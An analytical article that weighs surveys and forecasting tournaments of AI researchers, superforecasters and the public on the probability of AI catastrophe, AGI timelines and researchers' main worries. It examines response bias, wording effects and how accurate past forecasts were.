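The most common criticism is that 85% of the people contacted did not take part. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that a 15% response rate is normal or high for a survey of this kind. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more people had lower rates. The analysis suggested a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similarly sized survey by a University College London team had a response rate of 4%.

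A normal response rate doesn't establish that the people who answered were typical, however, and a fairly small difference between them and those who didn't respond could move the median. On the general question, 57.8% of respondents put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. If the share among those who didn't respond would have been below about 49%, roughly nine percentage points lower, the median for everyone contacted would have been below 5%.

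Grace's best evidence against such a gap comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer to the direct questions was 5%, the same as the whole sample's, so that median did not depend on worried people being especially keen to take part. Safety researchers probably did respond more often than others, as Grace accepts, but there are too few of them to account for the result.

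This evidence is weaker against the opposite possibility, that sceptics stayed away on purpose. Grace knows of a few cases. In the 2024 round she let people who declined say why, and only twelve gave a reason. Two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as helping campaigns to slow AI down. Grace thinks such people are unlikely to make up as much as 10% of non-respondents.

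If all the deliberate refusers would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the median would stay at 5% as long as deliberate refusers made up less than about 16% of non-respondents. Two in twelve is 17%, just above that threshold, though twelve people are far too few to estimate the share reliably. Even at 17%, the median would fall only slightly below 5%.

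Some groups responded less often than others, which would affect the results in different ways. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They were only about a tenth of the people contacted, so their lower response rate can't have changed the totals much. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

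A related complaint is that respondents dropped out when they reached the questions about extinction. Few did in 2023, when 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and at least 90% of those who saw each ordinary question answered it. Grace calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the questions had been among the least worried, the medians would still have been 5%. The complaint has more force against the 2022 survey, which only 73% of the 738 respondents finished, according to Grace and colleagues.

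The complaint that only a handful of people answered each version of the extinction question applies more to the 2022 survey than to the 2023 one. The three versions used in 2023 received 2,637 answers in total, from about 95% of respondents. In the smallest group, of 655 people, the margin of error on the mean was about 1.7 percentage points. In 2022 the team used two versions, which 149 and 162 people answered, and the margins were around four points, so critics who had seen only those results had reason to be cautious.

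### Whether the questions suggest doom

Grace's team invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He says many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective.

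Grace thinks this kind of criticism misjudges what the survey contains. Much of the survey concerns when AI will be able to do particular tasks. Half the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks before they saw any mention of extinction, and the direct questions came near the end. The general question lists good outcomes as well as bad ones, and the median answer was still 5%.

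Those are fair answers to the criticism that the survey is mostly about doom, but they don't show that mentioning extinction doesn't affect responses. Even the general question gives extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, so every version of the survey mentions it.

The question format clearly made some difference. The mean for the worst outcome was 9% when respondents had to spread 100% over five outcomes, but the mean was 16.2% when they were asked directly about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances. One would expect the five-outcome question to produce the higher mean, because it assumes that high-level machine intelligence gets built and counts any extremely bad result. Perhaps people give a danger more weight when they are asked about it alone. The median was 5% in both cases, so Dietterich's objection counts more against the means than against the medians.

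Other surveys, several of which Grace and colleagues list, also suggest that the profession's estimate isn't fixed at 5%. In 2019, another team asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML a similar question about long-run outcomes, and the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 2%. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, only 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* starts from an open question about what worries researchers most and reports "a very different story" from the usual one about existential risk.

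### Funding

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on reducing risks from AI, paid for the survey. Critics suspect that this gave Grace's team a reason to find high numbers. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to get, so her team had little to gain from pleasing funders. She adds that much of the money went to respondents, and that it would make little sense to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias in who answers while trying to create that same bias.

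Outsiders can't verify anyone's motives, but they can look for distortion in the results, because the team registered its planned analysis in advance and released the anonymised data and the full set of questions. These safeguards don't cover the choice of questions. Funders who care about extinction are more likely to support a survey that asks about it, so this objection leads back to Dietterich's.

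### Answers that change with the wording

This criticism is the most damaging, and Grace largely accepts it. Her team's own experiments supply most of the evidence.

The clearest examples of wording affecting the answers concern dates. The team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two events sound almost the same, yet the pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The form of the question also had a large effect. Forecasts reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years when the team named a probability and asked for a date, but in 34 years when it named dates and asked for probabilities.

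The extinction answers contain a similar inconsistency. A catastrophe that happens because people can't control advanced AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable than all kinds together. But the question about control got a median answer of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the broader question. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap could be due to chance, but this is unlikely because the difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error. The 2022 answers differed in the same direction. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the catastrophe feel more likely.

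The 100-year limit had a smaller effect, lowering the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% and leaving the median unchanged. Either respondents thought most of the danger lay within those 100 years, or they paid little attention to the limit.

A stronger criticism is that people who write 5% may mean something far smaller. In a wording experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave vastly lower estimates after seeing examples of rare events. Grace replies that someone who had a tiny probability in mind but felt obliged to give a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1 rather than 5. She also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so would have had more practice with small probabilities, gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. This makes a gross misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't show that 5% is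 accurate, since people may spend a lot of time on a danger because they already think it is large.

It is also unclear what outcome the numbers describe. Grace concedes that literal extinction may have been a relatively small part of what respondents had in mind, since some wrote about other catastrophes in their comments. The answers therefore don't support a headline that reports a 5% chance of extinction.

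Her remaining defence is that the average of many poor guesses can still be good. Like Condorcet's theorem, this requires independent errors. The wording effects show that some errors are shared, because the same phrase shifted whole groups' answers in the same direction. A larger sample would not remove these shared errors.

Grace calls the figures rough estimates, not reliable forecasts. She values them partly because people used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The survey refutes that claim regardless of which wording of the question is used. It is much weaker evidence about whether the true probability is closer to 1% or to 20%.

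### Changes since 2016

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all of the questions from earlier rounds, so the answers can be compared over seven years.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of extremely good outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
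| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Researchers' attitudes shifted most before ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2022, they became less confident of an extremely good future and much more supportive of safety research, and they rated Russell's problem as more important and harder. The large change in their expected dates came later, between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023.

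The 5% median did not change. Either researchers held a stable view, or 5% is what many people write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it. On the general question, the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. But the means barely changed on the direct questions asked in both years. The 2023 survey drew on four more venues than the 2022 survey, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two venues held very similar views to the full sample, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the fall.

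Some of the forecasts already look dated. In 2023, the pooled forecast was that AI would be able to replicate a high-quality machine learning paper in 12 years and to research and write one in 19. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced its automated research intern. Respondents who have watched AI advance faster than they expected might now give different probabilities of catastrophe, but it is hard to tell from the survey whether those would be higher or lower. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, but the median risk did not change.

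Views on how fast AI should progress may have shifted more. In a new survey, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, 34.7% of Grace's respondents preferred slower progress. The two results don't measure a trend, because Grace's team asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic and did not offer a halt as an option.

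## Surveys that ask researchers what worries them

Asking people for the probability of extinction puts extinction in their minds. A team at University College London (UCL) avoided this by asking AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk. This is compatible with the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, where the median researcher saw a 5% chance of something like extinction, because a researcher can see that chance and still worry most about something else.

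### How the UCL team ran its survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of researchers with papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. The team collected papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and found 165,226 authors. They emailed a random 99,516 of them in June 2024, offered no payment, and closed the survey a month later. UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, paid for the work, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), which gave the first results.

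The UCL sample is broader than the Expert Survey's, which covered authors at six leading venues. It includes scientists who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American that the Expert Survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Sampling from arXiv partly addresses that complaint, because it doesn't depend on a choice of conferences. But 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey is weak evidence about the views of engineers at frontier companies.

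O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. The two rates are based on different groups. The higher rate matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished, and the UCL team analysed 4,260 of those, which is 4.3% of everyone invited. Grace also objects in her FAQ for AI Impacts that the team doesn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure bias in who replied. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who wanted to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

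### What researchers said worried them most

The open question received 3,718 answers. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

The table gives the eight most common worries, followed by the two closest to the dispute over AGI.

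| Worry | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 8.8 |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1 |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4 |
| General effects on society | 5.2 |
| Hype | 5.1 |
| Bias | 4.5 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0 |
| Existential risk | 3.4 |

Existential risk came sixteenth, but its rank depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. The team put an answer saying that AGI was approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety" in a separate category for unspecified safety fears, which had 1.6% of answers. Human disempowerment (1.0%) and advanced AI (2.0%) also had their own categories. Adding these three to the categories for existential risk and for alignment and control gives at most 12%, and probably less because some answers belonged to several categories. That would exceed malicious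 use, the largest single category, but would still be well below the nearly 25% who mentioned some form of malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use.

Some worries about malicious use may also have been worries about catastrophe. A researcher afraid of terrorists using AI to engineer a virus could have written only "bad actors". Ananya Karanam of the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, who did most of the sorting, notes that few people who mentioned misuse gave specific examples, and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The team doesn't report how often a second person sorting the answers independently would have chosen the same categories.

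Even on the most generous count, about seven in eight researchers named something other than the dangers of advanced AI itself. The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities as in industry, so the low figure doesn't simply reflect the number of academics.

In the same survey, answers depended heavily on the form of the question. When respondents could tick several harms from a list, 77% ticked misinformation, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. Only 8.8% named it in the open question. That lower figure does not mean that most researchers are unconcerned about misinformation, and the same is true of the 3.4% for existential risk.

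### Benefits, risks and the speed of development

Tech Brew reported that 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. In a 2023 survey of the British public that O'Donovan and colleagues use for comparison, 28% saw more risks.

Someone who answers that AI's risks and benefits are "about equal" may expect little of either or a great deal of both. Bao and colleagues distinguished these cases by measuring perceived risks and benefits separately in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which the UCL team summarises. They classed 41% of the scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they saw high risks and high benefits, and only 0.2% as indifferent. A scientist can therefore view AI favourably overall and still be seriously concerned about its dangers.

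The UCL team also asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining AGI. About half (51%) agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Among all respondents, 29% supported that and about 40% opposed it, though some opponents may be content with the current pace rather than want a slowdown.

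People who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (5% vs. 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% vs. 10%). So belief that AGI was inevitable was associated with more enthusiasm for speed and more fear of catastrophe, though not necessarily in the same people. Perhaps some respondents saw little point in delaying something they considered unavoidable, but the survey can't confirm this because it had no question about their reasons.

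### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. Its panel of 24 researchers included Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take the Expert Survey. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics, 53% were based in North America, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

In the result that attracted most attention, 76% of those who answered thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for instance, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76% is roughly 110 to 200 people. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported it as 76% of all 475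 respondents, which would be 361 people.

AI has advanced considerably since the survey. When the panel wrote its report, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The panel's reasons for doubt included weak long-term planning and an inability to keep learning, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. OpenAI's automated research intern, announced in September 2026, can do work that would take a person days, which greatly weakens the doubt about planning. It is harder to tell whether the 76% were wrong about scaling, because developers did more than enlarge the models of 2024. They also relied heavily on training models to reason through problems, and the survey question doesn't make clear whether that counts as a current approach.

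Another of the survey's questions was ambiguous in a similar way. In the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, 79% of respondents said that the perception of AI's capabilities did not match reality. The chapter presents this as a complaint about hype, but the question didn't distinguish between overestimating AI and underestimating it. Henry Kautz, another member of the panel, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems and are a year or two behind the technology. If Kautz is right, even a well-run survey of researchers partly measures their impressions of older models.

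Old results can keep influencing policy debates. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, a 2025 policy essay, cites the AAAI report in discussing doubts that language models will lead to AGI. The essay also says the models show "no signs" of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023, so a policymaker who relied on it would have been poorly prepared for the following year.

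Researchers can doubt that current methods will lead to AGI without thinking AGI would be safe. In the same survey, 77% prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, and 82% wanted AGI under public control if private companies developed it. Yet 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place.

### Why 3% and 5% are compatible

The UCL figure is a share of people, while the Expert Survey's 5% is the probability the median respondent gave. Either could change a lot without affecting the other. The table shows three imaginary groups of 100 researchers.

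| Estimates of the chance of extinction | Share naming it as their top worry (%) | Median estimate (%) | Mean estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 say 5% | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| All 100 say 5% | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 say 90%, 97 say 0.1% | 3 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

In the first two groups, people agree about the danger but differ about what to worry about most. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may be almost certain that misinformation will damage elections, and name misinformation because it is likelier and would happen sooner. Another with the same beliefs may name extinction because it would be much worse. Respondents to the UCL question had to decide for themselves whether likelihood, severity or how soon the harm would come mattered most. In the third group, a few people are terrified and everyone else is almost unconcerned, yet the share naming extinction is the same as in the first.

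Respondents to the Expert Survey gave low probabilities of extinction but had strong everyday worries, most of all about the spread of false information. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* also reports that 71% warned of AI widening economic inequality.

The surveys are still somewhat in tension. On the Expert Survey's general question, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If the UCL respondents held similar views, most people who saw that much risk named something else as their main worry. A sceptic could argue that they didn't believe their numbers, since a sincere belief in a 10% chance of extinction ought to outweigh concerns about hype or biased software. But the question had no time limit, and people often worry less about distant dangers than their size would justify. Asking the same people for both a probability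 and a top worry, and then to explain any mismatch, would help show which explanation is right, but neither team did this.

The UCL answers provide some evidence about how alarmed researchers were. If most researchers in 2024 had thought that AI would probably kill everyone within ten years, far more than 3% would surely have mentioned it. The answers are much weaker evidence about whether researchers put the risk at 5% or 0.1%.

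### The argument over which question to ask

O'Donovan and colleagues think asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future. They argue that this hides the diversity and uncertainty normal in science, and leaves no room for people to describe risks in their own way. They draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people slightly further away.

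Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the Expert Survey and later regretted it, telling Scientific American that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Dietterich, who also received the survey, added that respondents weren't asked to support their predictions, and doubted that most had done a careful risk analysis.

The criticism about diversity applies more to headlines than to the survey data. A single median hides disagreement, but Grace and colleagues published the full range of answers, which shows a great deal of it. Open answers show a different kind of diversity, in the subjects people care about. They show little about uncertainty, because someone who writes "misinformation" hasn't said how sure they are that it will do serious harm. The variety of worries therefore doesn't establish the UCL team's conclusion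 that researchers closest to AI are more uncertain.

Grace defends probability questions mainly by arguing that policy can't avoid guesses about the future. A government that decides whether to speed up a technology or regulate it is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. In the FAQ for AI Impacts, she argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. A question about people's top worry can't replace those estimates, because it doesn't measure how likely they think any disaster is, and a disaster that isn't their top worry may still justify precautions.

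For this reason, the UCL results don't support all of the team's advice. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The survey is good evidence that researchers care about those present harms. A government could reasonably use it to help choose which problems to study or whom to consult. Officials could also learn about concerns that a survey about extinction might miss, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. But the fact that few respondents named a risk first doesn't show that the risk is negligible.

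Probability surveys have the opposite limitation. A policymaker can learn from them that many researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, and roughly how widely their estimates vary, which may justify paying for a more careful investigation. But the surveys don't identify which failure would cause the catastrophe or which safeguard would prevent it, so a minister with only the 5% figure would not know what to regulate.

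## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The surveys described so far questioned each researcher once, and few of their answers about danger can be checked soon. In forecasting tournaments and standing panels, participants explain their estimates in writing. Tournament participants also read each other's arguments and revise their estimates. If a question can be answered within a few years, the organisers score the forecasts against what happened. Most work of this kind on AI risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute.

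### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the results reflect only what they thought at that time.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and experts first forecast alone, then worked in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, let them argue, and asked for forecasts again.

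Ordinary scoring doesn't work for forecasts of extinction, because the organisers would have to wait until 2100 and nobody would be alive to collect a prize for predicting it correctly. For questions that ran past 2030, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately got the highest scores. Participants could also win prizes for good written explanations.

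Two questions concerned deaths caused by AI. A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in the population below 5,000. Both are narrower than existential catastrophe, which need not involve any deaths. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 (%) | By 2050 (%) | By 2100 (%) |
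|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35 | 5 | 12 |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02 | 1.1 | 3 |

After months of argument, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Neither group had changed the other's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports similarly little change when the institute later paired sceptics with concerned experts.

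The expert medians come from only about 30 people. The tournament's experts as a whole also had closer ties than most researchers to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, and among the top fifth of superforecasters it was 0.088%. Nobody has established that people who predict their colleagues well also predict the distant future well. If they do, this pattern would favour the low estimates. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar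 notes that they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

People can disagree about the size of a risk and still agree on where extra money should go. The two groups' estimates of the danger from AI differed eightfold, but both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats. The one exception came in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing spending on catastrophic risks. They put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was underfunded at the time.

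### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and will run for three years. It is more like a repeated survey than a tournament. About once a month, members answer new questions and explain their answers. The institute sometimes repeats an old question to see who has changed their mind.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the first results from a panel of 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answered questions.

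LEAP's superforecasters are no longer more sceptical than its experts about the speed of AI progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen. It defined AGI as an AI on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median probability of 80% in both groups. If it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Someone who held the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so these figures don't mean that the experts expect AGI by then.

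The public expects slower AI progress than superforecasters and experts do. The research group METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. Superforecasters expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037.

In May and June 2026 the panel considered catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table's first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the other two come from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

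| What experts assumed about AI by 2030 | By 2030 (%) | By 2050 (%) | By 2100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Slow progress: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08 | 1 | 2 |
| Rapid progress: AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The 5% for 2100 is less than half the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. But LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, while the 2022 figure came from AI specialists alone, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

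The difference between slow and rapid progress is more informative, because the same people answered for both. Their median estimate for 2100 is five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. But the comparison doesn't measure what a deliberate slowdown would achieve. Progress might be slow because the technology turned out to be difficult, and that world could differ in many ways from one where governments held back a technology that worked.

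The same panel that associated rapid AI progress with a greater risk of catastrophe later forecast large benefits from it too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the experts' median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. They also expected rapid progress to mean about 1.1 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050.

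All three groups rated smaller disasters as much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

Some of the more alarming headlines reflect a lower threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. The 272 experts judged each of the 24 types of AI risk more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. But the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.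 LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. LEAP also asked about smaller disasters, with the same $100 billion threshold, and its experts' medians imply a chance of about 15% by 2031. That is much closer to the Delphi results than LEAP's 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030.

LEAP also covers policy. The median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released both models, which shows how a question precise enough to score can easily exclude events its readers would care about.

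### A vote share reported as a probability

In November 2025 the institute announced that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer. But the survey had asked what percentage of panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as "best matching" what had happened, not how likely the rapid scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the answers were predicted vote shares, from which nobody could work out the respondents' probabilities.

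Two forecasters can both report that they expect 23% of the panel, on average, to choose "rapid", yet disagree about the chance that most of the panel will. One may be certain that progress will be uneven and that exactly 23% will choose "rapid", which leaves no chance of a majority. The other may see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and think that otherwise nobody will, which makes the chance of a majority 23%.

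The institute asked the question this way because no official statistic will show whether progress was "rapid", and a later vote gives the organisers a result to score the forecasts against. Connacher Murphy, who helped write the LEAP report, defended the use of probabilities on these grounds in a personal reply to Bouchard, but agreed that the report should have said "best matching". A second critic, who writes as titotal, then pressed the point about vote shares, and by December 2 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. They now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

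The 2026 AGI question avoids this mistake. It also depends on what panelists will say later, but the forecast is the probability that more than half of them will agree, which is a definite event.

Bouchard originally objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and might have pulled people's estimates upwards. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Murphy replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Now that OpenAI has its automated research intern, the scenario no longer looks too ambitious about software.

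### How wording changed the public's answers

In 2023, the institute also published the most striking experimental evidence that wording matters. The respondents were members of the public, not AI researchers or the tournament's experts and superforecasters.

Respondents' median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%, or 1 in 20, when they answered in percent. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller.

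The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Someone answering in percent may write 5 to mean "unlikely", without considering anything below 1. But people who have just read the newborn president example may also give a number similar to the one in it, and the median was close to that number.

The public's smaller answer is not a reliable measure of what people really believed. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes unrelated to human activity at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's smaller answer covered every cause, including nuclear war and AI, yet it was about 650 times lower. Most respondents probably had no settled estimate that either question format could have measured.

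The experiment is a strong reason to distrust public polls that ask for a percentage chance of extinction, but it is weaker evidence about experts. People in the tournament spent months on their forecasts and were willing to use very small numbers. The superforecasters, for example, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. The researchers who took the Expert Survey on Progress in AI probably fall between the public and the tournament participants, since they are used to working with numbers but answered without long preparation. Giving each format to a random half of such a group would show how far the problem extends to them. Murphy says LEAP includes its own tests of framing.

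### What forecasters got right and wrong

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to this result and to the scores AI achieved on three benchmarks.

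| What AI achieved | Superforecasters (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |

Events that a good forecaster gives a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen, but four surprises in the same direction suggest that participants misjudged the speed of AI progress, and that superforecasters misjudged it more. The four results aren't independent, however, because faster progress in general would have raised them all.

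The experts' higher expectations did not always make them more accurate. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The typical participant was no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's.

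A different group made better forecasts about AI over a shorter period. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 respondents to a survey from the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most respondents were early in their careers, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

The forecasters' median prediction for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the best score on one programming benchmark, predicting 88% when the result was 80.9%, and underestimated it on a test of hacking skills, predicting 62% when the result was 82%.

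The forecasters were less accurate about events other than benchmark results. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that this rating would rise from medium to high, and it did.

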